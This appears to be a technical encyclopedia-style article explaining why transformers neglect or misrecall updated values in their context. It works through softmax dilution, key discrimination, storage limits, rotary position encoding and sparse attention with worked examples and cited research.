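# Limited attention capacity as an explanation of neglect and overwriting in a transformer's context

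## How attention works and what a limit on it could mean

Limited attention capacity is a proposed explanation for some errors that transformers, the neural networks behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, make even when the prompt contains the information needed to answer correctly. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) introduces the problem with a hospital record that lists a patient's blood pressure as 120 at triage, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. If a user asks for the current reading, the correct answer is 125, but a model may return 128 or 120. Larger models rarely make this mistake with only three readings, but many models in Wang and Sun's tests failed once each variable had been updated dozens or hundreds of times.

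Attention is the operation that carries information from earlier text to the point where the model produces its next word. According to the explanation, attention is in short supply, so items in the prompt compete for it and some get too little. "Short supply" can mean at least three things, which predict different failures. Depending on the meaning, the lost reading may be gone, present but hard to tell from its rivals, or present and distinct but not selected.

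### From tokens to attention weights

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors and adds its result to them, and what it adds persists unless a later layer cancels it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum at each position the residual stream.

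Part of every layer works on one position at a time. Moving information between positions is the job of the attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each layer. From the residual stream a head computes three vectors at every position. The query describes what the head should match from where it stands, the key describes what a position has to offer for matching, and the value holds the content that the head copies when a match succeeds. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, gave the rule that combines them. For a single query *q*, with keys *k*₁ to *kₙ* and values *v*₁ to *vₙ*, it reads:

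$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{s_i}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j v_j$$

Here *sⱼ* is the attention score of position *j*, and *d* is the number of components in a key (64 in the original model, which had eight heads per layer). The middle expression is the softmax function, which turns scores of any size into positive attention weights *aⱼ* that sum to 1.

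Suppose a head processing the hospital record has keys of four components, and the question about the current reading produces the query (2, 2, 0, 0). The first component stands for "blood-pressure reading" and the second for "late in the record". The keys for 120 and 128 are both (2, 0, 0, 0), and the key for 125 is (2, 1, 0, 0). Ignoring all other tokens, the dot products are 4, 4 and 6. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 2 and 3, whose exponentials are 7.39, 7.39 and 20.09. The weights are therefore 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The head's output mixes the three value vectors in these proportions, and later layers convert the mixture into a probability for each possible next token.

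If a fourth reading, 131, is added early in the record with the same key as the other old ones, the score of 125 is still 3, but its weight drops to 0.48, and the three old readings together hold 0.52. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, analyse a one-layer model in which the probability of copying a value equals its attention weight. In such a model, the head would now return an old reading slightly more often than the current one. This is an old-value error, in which a model asked for a variable's current value returns one that later text has replaced. A model that always outputs its most likely token would still answer 125, because no single old reading has a higher weight. Adding old readings with lower scores shrinks the margin, but a wrong answer from that model would need some other cause as well.

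The weights sum to 1 because they are computed with softmax. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) also tried a sigmoid, which maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1, so a high weight at one position doesn't lower the weight at another. Even with softmax, the constraint applies to one head at one query. Every other head, layer and position has its own weights that sum to 1, so a limit on one head does not by itself limit the whole model. Vaswani's team noted that averaging over positions reduces effective resolution, and proposed multiple heads to counteract this.

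### Induction heads

The toy calculation assumed that the key for 125 contains "blood-pressure reading". The token is only a number, so an earlier step must have added that information to the key. The best-known mechanism for this is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* as a pair of heads in different layers. The earlier head copies into each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of 125 now includes the information that BP came before it. When BP appears again, the later head matches it to that information, attends to 125 and raises the probability of 125 as the next token. In their notation, the pattern is [A][B] … [A] → [B], and it works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training.

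This is how a prompt can supply an association that the weights do not contain. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, stress that such learning happens "without any updates to their weights". It is less certain how much of this learning induction heads account for. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models and mainly correlational evidence for large ones. A later experiment, in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), set the output of all induction heads to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. The performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so it also had another way to predict the sequences. Disabling the same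 number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect.

In the hospital record, BP comes before 120, 128 and 125, so all three readings satisfy the matching condition. The rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] does not determine which B to copy when several have followed A. To pick the latest, the head also needs information about their order.

### Why nothing in the cache changes

In a standard transformer, the error cannot come from 128 being written over 120, as a new file replaces an old one. Language models of this kind use a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax and so gives it a weight of exactly zero. The input vector at position *i* depends only on token *i* and its place in the sequence. Each layer then computes its vector at *i* only from the previous layer's vectors at positions 1 to *i*, so by induction the result depends only on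 tokens 1 to *i*. Adding text afterwards therefore leaves every earlier vector, key and value unchanged at every layer.

Software relies on this fact. It computes each token's keys and values once and keeps them in a key-value cache, which later tokens read but do not change. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states the property formally for all layers. Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, gives a short proof along the lines above and also checks it in practice. He computed the cache for a set of paragraphs before any question existed, loaded it, and compared the model's answers with those it gave when paragraphs and question arrived together as text. Over 500 questions on one model and 200 on another, not one answer differed. (In a smaller companion test a single score was off by one point in a hundred, which he puts down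 to noise.)

Causal attention with a complete cache has this property, but other designs lack it. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) points out that in models whose tokens attend in both directions, each new token would change the keys and values everywhere. Some systems, such as *KeyDiff* (2025), save memory by evicting entries from the cache, and those entries are lost. Linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size state matrix, can also lose information it once held.

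The cached entry for 120 cannot record that 120 is out of date, because the entry depends only on the text up to that point. Its key is the same as it would be if 120 had remained the last reading. In *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat this as a defect of the standard design, in which keys "remain fixed" and encode only what came before them. They propose updating the keys of earlier tokens as more text arrives. Without such a change, either the later reading's own entry must record that it replaced an earlier one, or the model must work this out when it answers.

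Measurements on conversations fit this picture. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined 304 points in 258 dialogues where a speaker changed an earlier choice. It used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal state, to distinguish the old value from the new one. Where each value was mentioned, the probes identified the old one with an accuracy of 0.87 to 0.90 across models and the new one with 0.89 to 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so both values had survived the update. At the point of decision, however, a probe for which value was current did little better than guessing. This does not prove that the information was absent, since the model may encode it in a form that a simple classifier misses.

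"Overwriting" in a standard transformer can therefore arise either when a head at the answer position distributes its weight over intact entries, or earlier, in the vectors of later tokens. Suppose the record continues with "the patient is stable", and the vectors at those words summarise the readings so far. If the summary wrongly favours 128, any later position that reads it instead of the original entry will carry the same mistake. Information can actually be lost in these summaries, because each residual stream has a finite number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues expected high demand for that space, and they saw hints that some components erase what earlier layers have written.

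### Neglect, overwriting and the direction of interference

Neglect is a failure in which information in the context has less influence on the answer than the task requires. For example, a long medical note mentions a penicillin allergy once, and the model recommends penicillin even though no other allergy entry contradicts the first. In-context overwriting is a separate failure, in which the model can no longer retrieve an earlier association after later ones have followed. Suppose the model could report the triage reading when the record was short but cannot after a hundred more readings. Later text has then overwritten the reading in this behavioural sense, although its cache entry is intact.

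Psychologists who study human memory distinguish two directions of interference, and Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, apply the distinction to language models. Their example is a patient's blood pressure, tracked through a twelve-hour emergency visit. In proactive interference, earlier associations impair recall of the latest one. A question that tests for this is "What is the current reading?" In retroactive interference, later associations impair recall of the first, and the test question is "What was the initial reading?" Chattaraj and Raj give a model the same sequence in both cases and change only the question, so any difference in accuracy comes from the direction of recall. Proactive interference typically produces old-value errors, while in-context overwriting is the extreme form of retroactive interference. Both differ from catastrophic forgetting,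 in which further training changes a model's weights and erodes what it had learned.

### Three limits

Wang and Sun explain their results by a "limited anti-interference capacity", a single pool that more updates, more variables and longer values all use up. To separate this from the effect of length, they ran an experiment in which the stream of updates stayed the same size and only the number of variables to report varied. Accuracy still fell as that number rose. They don't specify what the pool consists of, and it is also doubtful that there is only one. Across 39 models, Chattaraj and Raj found a correlation of just 0.21 between resistance to proactive and to retroactive interference, although a common capacity should make the two rise and fall together. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.49, so a moderate link remains possible, and they concede that one process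 with two bottlenecks would also fit their data. Behavioural scores alone will not settle these questions, so it helps to ask what in the transformer's mechanism could run short.

**The shared budget.** The weights at one query sum to 1, so when one position gains weight, others lose it. Every added position takes some weight, even if it is irrelevant. If 100 tokens of unrelated text with a score of 0 join the three readings in the toy example, each adds *e*⁰ = 1 to the denominator, and the weight on 125 falls from 0.58 to 0.15. This effect, called dilution, doesn't change the proportions among the readings, so 125 still has 2.7 times the weight of 120. Unrelated text should therefore produce neglect, in which the signal is too weak to matter, while old-value errors should require competing positions of the same kind, such as other readings. The fixed total does harm only when scores are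 limited, because a head that could raise the score of 125 without bound could bring its weight arbitrarily close to 1, however long the text.

**Discrimination.** The gap between two scores equals *q* · (*k*₁ − *k*₂)/√*d*, so it can be no larger than the length of the query times the distance between the two keys, divided by √*d*. Successive readings of one variable have much in common, so their keys may lie close together. If the key for 125 had 0.1 in its second component instead of 1, the weights would be 0.36 on 125 and 0.32 on each of the others, which is close to an even split even with only two competing readings and no filler. If a discrimination limit causes the error, the harm comes from similarity, so replacing the old blood-pressure readings with heart rates while keeping the length the same should remove the error.

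The limit could be on storage. A memory of fixed size can hold only so many associations before they corrupt one another. If this is what fails, then once the number of associations passes a threshold that depends on the memory's size, no method of reading will recover the lost item, and a larger memory will raise the threshold. This limit applies to linear attention, and it could apply to the vector at a single later position that has to summarise many readings at once. It does not apply to a complete key-value cache, which grows with every token.

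### Rival explanations

Some explanations of the same errors involve no shortage of attention. One is position bias, in which the model may favour certain places in the text regardless of their content. Many models use rotary encoding, which marks position by rotating queries and keys through an angle that grows with distance. Guo and colleagues derive its effect on the scores of a current and an old value whose keys have the same content. The gap between the scores is a sum of sine terms that can be positive or negative, so the more recent value does not always score higher. Chattaraj and Raj suspect that early tokens have an advantage because every later token can attend to them, but this is an after-the-fact interpretation that they have not tested inside a model. If position causes the errors, moving a reading should change the answer even when the set of competing readings stays the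 same.

The model may also have learned the wrong selection rule. Training could have rewarded copying the most frequent value, or the first, more often than the latest. The heads would then be well able to separate the readings but would pick the wrong one. More training on updates should fix such errors without any change to the architecture or the number of competing values, while a limit of the architecture would remain after that training. Chattaraj and Raj leave open whether the imbalance they found is built in or learned, and suggest comparing models at successive stages of training to find out.

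The last possibility is that the request is ambiguous and the model's answer is defensible. A person who mentions an old preference again late in a conversation may be returning to it. Guo and colleagues found this ambiguity in their test dialogues, so they ran a follow-up in which the late mention was explicitly historical. Moving that mention closer to the question, with the messages otherwise identical, raised the share of answers giving the old value from 14.8% to 36.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Ambiguity cannot explain the rise, because the wording did not change, so the result points to placement. The effect also depends on the model, since GPT-4o never gave the old value in either arrangement.

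| Explanation | Fate of the lost information | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | Intact, with too little weight | Even unrelated text lowers the weight on the right position when scores stay the same |
| Discrimination limit | Intact, hard to tell from its rivals | Harm depends on similarity; dissimilar text of equal length does none |
| Storage limit | Corrupted or gone | Past a certain load no readout recovers it; a larger memory moves that point |
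| Position bias | Intact, in an unfavoured place | Moving the item changes the answer while the rivals stay the same |
| Learned selection rule | Intact and distinct, passed over | Further training removes the error at the same load and head size |
| Ambiguous request | Intact, and arguably not what the user asked for | Clearer wording removes the error, and careful human readers also disagree |

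## Theory: attention weights that must sum to one

The shared budget is the easiest of the possible limits to put into numbers. Suppose a head's query matches one relevant token among *n*, and the other *n* − 1 tokens all have the same score, lower by a margin *D*. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the common score may as well be 0 and the relevant one *D*. The relevant token then adds *e*ᴰ to the denominator and every other token adds 1, which gives the relevant token a weight of

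$$w=\frac{e^{D}}{e^{D}+n-1}$$

If the relevant token's score before the softmax is 5 higher than every other token's, it gets about 148 times the weight of any other. That is 0.60 of the head's attention among 100 tokens, but only 0.13 among 1,000.

Solving for *D* shows that keeping a chosen weight *w* requires a margin of *D* = ln(*w*/(1 − *w*)) + ln(*n* − 1). For 90% of the attention, the margin must be at least ln(9(*n* − 1)).

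| Tokens in the context | Weight at a margin of 5 | Margin needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 16.0 |

Dilution can be severe if the margin stays fixed as the context grows, but the margin needed to prevent it increases by only 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. Whether dilution matters in practice depends on how large a margin a trained head can produce.

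### Competition from similar items

Real tokens do not all have the same score. If the relevant token's score is higher than token *j*'s by *Dⱼ*, the relevant token's weight is 1/(1 + Σ*e*^(−*Dⱼ*)), so a competing token reduces that weight less when its own score is lower. *Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026), which proposes placing attention inside a recurrent loop, describes dilution as making the weight roughly inversely proportional to the number of competing tokens with nearly the same score. That number grows in proportion to the length of the text only in the worst case.

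Old values of the same variable are likely to produce near-ties. If the current blood-pressure reading scores 2 higher than each of *k* old readings, and we ignore all other text, its share of the attention is *e*²/(*e*² + *k*). That is about 88% with one old reading, 48% with eight and 10% with 64. An unrelated token that scores 9 below the current reading gets only about 1/1,100 (*e*⁻⁷) of the weight of an old reading, so adding one old reading reduces the current reading's share as much as adding about 1,100 unrelated tokens.

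Even with 64 old readings, each holds only 1.4% of the attention, so the current reading still has the largest single weight. Old readings can outweigh it together if they repeat the same number, because copies of a number have similar value vectors and their weights add up in the head's output. At a margin of 2, the current reading has *e*² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of an old one, so eight old readings of 120 would outweigh a single current reading of 125. If the answer follows the weights, the model returns 120.

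### The dispersion theorem

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that dilution eventually reaches every softmax head that attends to the whole context. Their lemma assumes that all scores lie between two constants *m* and *M*, however long the text. It also allows for a temperature θ > 0, a number that divides the scores before the softmax and equals 1 in ordinary attention. Writing δ = *M* − *m* for the spread of the scores, every weight satisfies

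$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\theta}\;\le\; a_j\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}$$

The numerator of a weight is at most *e*^(*M*/θ), and the denominator is a sum of *n* terms that are each at least *e*^(*m*/θ), which gives the upper bound. Exchanging *M* and *m* gives the lower bound. Since δ and θ are constants, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

The theorem shows that transformers meet the lemma's assumption if their tokens come from a finite vocabulary and their layers consist of continuous feedforward networks and softmax attention. A finite set of input vectors fits inside a closed, bounded region. A continuous function maps this region to another closed, bounded region, and attention outputs a weighted average, which stays within the region spanned by the vectors it averages. After any fixed number of layers, the queries and keys therefore lie in regions whose size does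 not depend on *n*, so their dot products are also bounded independently of *n*. For any threshold ε, all weights are below ε once *n* exceeds *e*^(δ/θ)/ε.

The theorem does not apply to a head that attends only to the last few hundred tokens, or to one whose temperature falls as the context grows. It does apply to heads with rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys without changing their lengths, because a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths.

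The length at which dispersion sets in grows exponentially with the spread δ. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in Gemma 2B and 7B, two open models from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average across heads was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. With a spread of 5.8, a head could give a single token at most 8% of its attention at that length, even if every other token had the lowest possible score. The widest spreads were 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger. By the same formula, a spread of 14.8 would allow 90% on one token in a text of about 290,000 tokens, and 32.7 would allow it beyond ten trillion. These figures are upper limits, because in practice the other tokens do not all have the lowest score. The averages may also understate how wide a head's spread can be, since a code file may contain nothing for that head to match. Still, for the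 heads with the widest spread, the theorem barely limits attention to a single token at any length in use today.

The same team trained a one-head network to find the largest of up to 16 numbers and report its label, then tested it on larger sets. Accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 numbers to 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Guessing among the ten labels would give 10%. Dilution is probably only part of the cause. The numbers were uniform between 0 and 1, so the average gap between the largest and second largest of *n* numbers is 1/(*n* + 1), which shrinks from 0.06 to 0.00006 over this range. The head therefore also had to separate keys that were closer together. This would explain why lowering the temperature after training raised accuracy at 1,024 numbers only to 57.7%.

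### What keeps margins small

The spread has a ceiling that depends on the model's weights. Veličković and colleagues show that

$$\delta\le 2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\lVert y\rVert\,\max_i\lVert x_i\rVert$$

where σ_Q and σ_K are the largest factors by which the query and key matrices can stretch a vector, *y* is the vector that produces the query, and the *xᵢ* are those that produce the keys. Most transformers normalise these vectors just before this step, which leaves the two matrices in control. Training could in principle make them larger. The team suggests reasons why it doesn't: noise in the training labels discourages very large parameters, and the learning signal may vanish once attention is already sharp.

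The formula for *w* shows how strong this second effect is. The derivative of *w* with respect to the relevant token's score is *w*(1 − *w*), which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. A head that has reached 99% on texts of 1,000 tokens has a margin of 11.5, and further training on such texts does little to widen it. In a text of a million tokens, that margin gives the relevant token a weight of 9%. If this is why margins stay small, dilution in long texts depends as much on the lengths a model trained on as on its architecture, and training on longer texts should reduce it.

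### Rotary codes and unstable margins

The calculations so far treat *D* as fixed, but under rotary encoding it changes with distance. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, write the score of a query and a key at distance *m* as

$$S(m)=\mathrm{Re}\sum_{r=0}^{h-1} z_r\,e^{\,i m\omega_r},\qquad \omega_r=B^{-r/h}$$

The encoding groups the components of each vector into *h* pairs. The complex number *z_r* combines the *r*-th pair of the query with the *r*-th pair of the key. The constant *B*, called the base, sets how quickly the rotation slows from one pair to the next. In a head with 64 pairs and a base of 500,000, the fastest pair makes more than 5,200 full turns over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn.

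Du, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, prove that RoPE attention becomes unreliable as the context grows. It stops favouring near positions over much more distant ones. It also stops ranking keys consistently by content, so a key that outscores another at one position may score lower at a different one. The probability of each failure approaches 0.5.

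An approximation that Wu and colleagues use makes the figure of 0.5 plausible. Over a long stretch of text, the fast pairs behave like zero-mean random noise, while the slow pairs contribute a nearly steady margin. If that margin is twice the standard deviation of the noise, the better key scores below the other key at about 2% of distances. The share is 31% if the margin is half the standard deviation, and 50% if there is no margin. As the text gets longer, more pairs complete enough turns to count as fast, so the steady margin shrinks.

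A larger base slows RoPE's rotations. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) found that a head's preference for similar tokens over random ones decays with distance, and derived a minimum base for each context length. Du and colleagues add that a larger base makes positions harder to tell apart, so no base preserves both the preference for similar tokens and the ability to distinguish positions. A model needs both to report the latest of several readings.

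It is less clear how close trained models come to this limit. Du and colleagues conclude from their experiments that using many heads and layers does not overcome it. Wu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that proof, object that the proof assumes a regularity across components that trained heads lack. Their own version drops this assumption and covers a single head in a single layer. For a given comparison between two keys, and under further technical conditions, they derive a length beyond which the head must either reverse its preference too often or respond too weakly to a shift of one position. They also rescaled the fast components without any training, which raised accuracy on some long-text tasks by as much as 20 to 25 percentage points, so at least those models had been well short of what their architecture allowed.

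The rotary result concerns the size and sign of *D*, which the shared budget takes as given.

### Is logarithmic growth cheap?

The obvious reply to the dispersion theorem is that the required margin grows only with ln *n*, so a model could multiply its scores by a factor that grows at the same rate. With a factor of *c* ln *n*, the term *e*ᴰ becomes *n*^(*cD*), and the weight becomes

$$w=\frac{n^{cD}}{n^{cD}+n-1}$$

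This weight tends to 1 as the number of tokens grows if *cD* is above 1, and to 0 if *cD* is below 1. At *cD* = 1.5, it rises from 0.97 among 1,000 tokens to 0.999 among a million. At *cD* = 0.8, it falls from 0.20 to 0.06 over the same range. Scaling therefore prevents dilution only in heads whose original margin was large enough. If a head prefers the wrong token, scaling strengthens that preference too.

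The logarithm also depends on the competing scores staying equally far below the top one as their number grows. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead place keys at random on a sphere in *d* dimensions, and the head must pick the one nearest to its query. Adding keys then brings the runners-up closer. If the scores are multiplied by β, keys within about 1/√β of the query get comparable weight. There are roughly *n*β^(−(*d*−1)/2) such keys, and their number stays near one only if β grows as *n*^(2/(*d*−1)).

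In 64 dimensions this is a mild requirement. Going from 1,000 keys to a million raises the necessary factor by a quarter, whereas ln *n* doubles. But the relevant dimension is that of the set in which the keys lie. For keys on a curve, the exponent is 2, and the same increase in keys multiplies the necessary factor by a million. Successive readings of one variable that differ only in their order might lie close to such a curve. If they do, the discrimination limit would cause problems long before unrelated filler did. Bruno and colleagues note that other models of random scores lead to √(ln *n*) and attribute the differences to the geometry of the competing scores.

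### Several heads and layers

*DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) shows that the theorem extends to weighted averages of the attention weights of finitely many softmax heads, which also disperse. If no head can give a token more than *e*^δ/*n*, their average can't either. But an ordinary transformer doesn't average its heads' weights. Each head has its own output, so one head with a wide margin may be enough, regardless of the others.

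Depth helps in a different way, by letting a model search in stages. Finding one token in a million with a single read takes a margin of 16.0 for 90% of the weight. Suppose instead that one layer picks the best token within each of 1,000 segments of 1,000 tokens, and the next layer picks among the 1,000 results. Keeping 95% at each stage preserves 90% overall and requires a margin of only 9.9. But if the question comes at the end, the causal mask prevents the positions that summarise each segment from attending to it, so they can't select the token it needs. They would have to preserve whatever a later question might need, which makes the problem one of storage. Putting the question first removes this obstacle.

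### Attention that can assign zero

The dispersion theorem depends on softmax giving every token a positive weight. α-entmax, an alternative that Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) study in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, can assign exactly zero. For α > 1 the weight of token *i* with score *zᵢ* is

$$a_i=\big[(\alpha-1)z_i-\tau\big]_+^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}$$

where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with 0, and the threshold τ takes whatever value makes the weights sum to 1. As α approaches 1 the formula turns into softmax.

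Take *k* relevant tokens with score *D* and any number of others with score 0. Each relevant token gets exactly 1/*k* of the attention if the threshold is high enough to exclude the rest, which requires *D* ≥ *k*^(1−α)/(α − 1). This condition does not depend on the length of the text. At α = 1.5, a single relevant token needs a margin of 2 to hold all the attention. Under softmax, the same margin left the current reading with 10% of the attention against 64 old ones.

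A smaller margin still guarantees the current reading a minimum share. With α = 1.5 and a margin of 1, the current reading gets 36% of the weight against 64 old readings, compared with 4% under softmax, and its share never drops below 25% however many more old readings arrive. In general, the minimum at this α is (*D*/2)² for a margin of *D*. For a margin of 0.1, though, that is only 0.25%, so entmax helps little when the keys are nearly identical. Tokens with tied scores still have to split a total weight of 1.

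Exact zeros can also exclude a relevant token. At α = 1.5, any token that scores 2 or more below the highest one gets zero weight, whereas softmax would give it a small weight that later layers could amplify. With random scores, the highest one tends to rise as the text lengthens, so a relevant token with a fixed score can eventually fall below the threshold. Vasylenko and colleagues acknowledge this risk and let each head learn how to scale its scores with length. Without this scaling, entmax scored 66.8% on one of their recall tasks at 256 times the training length, compared with 80.2% for softmax.

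### From a small weight to a wrong answer

A small weight makes an item's information disappear completely only in an extreme case. Veličković and colleagues consider a single head that must detect one larger value among *n* − 1 copies of a smaller one. Once the larger value's weight falls below the precision of the computer's number format, the head gives the same output whether or not that value is present, so the network must get one of the two cases wrong.

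The relevant signal may remain easy to read even when its attention weight is low. If the filler tokens have value vectors of equal length in independent random directions, they largely cancel in the sum. Their combined contribution is then proportional to √(*n* − 1), while the relevant token's is proportional to *e*ᴰ. At a margin of 5 and 1,000 tokens, the relevant token's weight is 0.13, but its contribution is still 4.7 times as large as the filler's combined contribution. The two become equal at about 22,000 tokens. Real filler is less random, so it will cancel less completely, but a low attention weight is still weak evidence of neglect unless the filler's contribution is also known.

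Unlike filler, each old reading points to a possible answer, but a fixed total cannot change the order of the scores. If the current reading has the highest score, the fixed total alone could cause old-value errors only when the model samples its answer from the probabilities or when the weights on repeated values add up. If errors persist in a short prompt with distinct values and a model that always outputs its most likely token, they need another explanation, such as keys too similar to separate or a head that gives the wrong reading more weight.

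## Theory: how many associations a head or a fixed-size memory can hold

If the keys of the old and current readings are too similar, a softmax head can't favour the current one by much, even when the record is short. How serious this is depends on how many keys a head can distinguish. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* mutually perpendicular vectors, but the number of nearly perpendicular vectors can grow exponentially with *d*. Softmax can use these as keys because its exponential gives almost no weight to keys with much lower scores. Linear attention has no such exponential, and its fixed-size matrix reaches capacity with far fewer associations.

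### Keys that a softmax head can separate

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, derived an exponential capacity for attention by treating it as a memory. A Hopfield network stores a set of patterns and, given a cue that resembles one of them, moves towards that pattern. The classical version holds about 0.138*d* random patterns of *d* binary components if small errors are acceptable, or about nine patterns at *d* = 64. Ramsauer and colleagues gave the network a new update rule:

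$$\xi^{\text{new}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i x_i,\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}(\beta\,x_1\cdot\xi,\dots,\beta\,x_N\cdot\xi)$$

Here ξ is the cue, the *xᵢ* are the stored patterns, and β sets how sharply the weighting concentrates on the best match. With β = 1/√*d*, this is the attention formula, with the cue as the query and the patterns as keys. An attention head differs in that it returns values instead of keys and takes only one step, which is enough if the patterns are well separated.

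The separation of pattern *i* is the gap between its dot product with itself and its largest dot product with any other pattern:

$$\Delta_i=x_i\cdot x_i-\max_{j\neq i}x_i\cdot x_j$$

For a cue close enough to pattern *i*, the retrieval error is at most 2*e*(*N* − 1)*M e*^(−βΔᵢ), where *M* is the length of the longest pattern. The product βΔᵢ is the margin *D* from the dilution formula, so again, the number of competitors a head can have while still retrieving the pattern accurately grows as *e*ᴰ.

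The capacity grows exponentially with *d* because random patterns whose entries have a fixed typical size get further apart as *d* grows. Ramsauer and colleagues place the patterns at random on a sphere of radius *K*√(*d* − 1). With probability 1 − *p*, the network can store at least √*p* · *c*^((*d*−1)/4) of them, where *c* depends mainly on β and *K*. For β = 1, *K* = 3 and *p* = 0.001, the theorem guarantees 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and about 1.7 million in 64. With shorter patterns (*K* = 1), it guarantees 10 in 75 dimensions.

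The large capacity figure depends on very large scores. In 64 dimensions with *K* = 3 and β = 1, a pattern's score against itself is 567. The widest score spread that Veličković and colleagues measured in the Gemma models was 32.7. The theorem shows what softmax attention can do if keys have large norms and are unrelated, which differs considerably from what a trained head does with successive readings of one variable.

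Suppose a key's score against itself is 20, the cosine between any two blood-pressure keys is 0.9, and the cosine between a blood-pressure key and a heart-rate key is 0.1. A query equal to the key of the current blood pressure then has a margin of 18 over every heart rate but only 2 over every old blood pressure. The heart rates barely matter, while the old blood pressures compete as strongly as in the earlier example with a margin of 2. Ramsauer and colleagues describe the same behaviour in their network, which settles near the average of a group of patterns when they resemble one another and differ from the rest. They also report that heads in the early layers of trained transformers mostly average over everything, and heads in higher layers over subsets. Such averaging does harm only when the members of a group disagree, as the readings of a changing variable do.

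### How many relations the query and key matrices can encode

The Hopfield theorem takes the keys as given. In a transformer, each head has to compute its keys using one matrix for all tokens, from a residual stream that usually has fewer dimensions than there are things to represent. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) examines how many matching rules a single layer can encode under these conditions.

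His task, Relational Graph Recognition, starts from *m* items and a list of *m′* directed relations between them, such as "item 7 should attend to item 31". The context contains some of the items. For each of them, the layer must identify which other items in the context it is related to. The resource is the total key dimension *D*_K = *h d*_k, the number of heads times the width of each head's keys. If the residual stream has *d*_model dimensions, recovering every possible list of this size requires

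$$D_K=\Omega\!\left(\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}}\log\frac{m^2}{m'}\right)$$

where Ω means "at least a constant times".

The simplest proof works by counting bits. The query and key matrices together contain 2*d*_model*D*_K numbers, and if each carries a fixed number of usable bits, the layer can realise only a limited number of different lists of associations. If 6,144 items are each related to exactly one other, with no two sharing a target, there are 6,144! possible arrangements, and specifying one takes about 68,000 bits. With a residual stream of 768 dimensions and one usable bit per number, *D*_K must therefore be at least 45.

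Adler also constructs layers that come close to the bound. Each target gets a random signature of +1s and −1s as its key, and the item that should attend to it gets the same signature as its query. A correct pair then scores *d*_k, while a wrong pair scores only about √*d*_k. The difficulty is that *m* items don't fit into *d*_model dimensions without overlapping, so each item's vector also activates some of the others' signatures. For a head responsible for *B* items, this noise is about

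$$\frac{B}{d_{\text{model}}}\sqrt{d_k\log m}$$

and the head must keep it well below *d*_k. If one head serves all *m* items, *D*_K must grow as (*m*/*d*_model)² log *m*. If *m*/*d*_model heads serve *d*_model items each, (*m*/*d*_model) log *m* is enough. These figures are for a layer that takes the highest score over all heads. With softmax, the construction with many heads needs another factor of log *m*.

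More heads therefore help even when every item has only one target. The single-head result holds only for this construction, so a cleverer construction might do better. In experiments on the version without softmax, the smallest *D*_K that recovered nearly all relations was about 1.19 *m* log *m*/*d*_model, close to the prediction.

He also trained a full transformer layer with fixed token embeddings from GPT-2. In a task with 6,144 items, the layer had to map the query to its partner under a fixed arrangement learned in training, then find the item that the context paired with that partner. With two or more heads, accuracy rose smoothly with *D*_K, and the better ways of dividing the width among heads approached 100% at 512. With one head and a *D*_K of 256 or more, some runs ended near 0% and the others stalled around 81%. The total width was the same for every number of heads, so the advantage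 came from dividing it. The runs near 0% suggest that a single wide head is also harder to train, apart from any limit on its capacity.

The model's weights hold Adler's relations and the context only supplies the items, so his bound doesn't limit how many readings a prompt can contain. It could limit recall indirectly, since he suggests treating each combination of token and position as a separate item. Fifty variables with 100 updates each would then make 5,000 items. But the bound applies to arbitrary lists of relations, and "attend to the latest entry for this variable" is a regular rule that takes far fewer bits to specify than 5,000 unrelated pairs. A model that has learned the rule could stay well within the bound.

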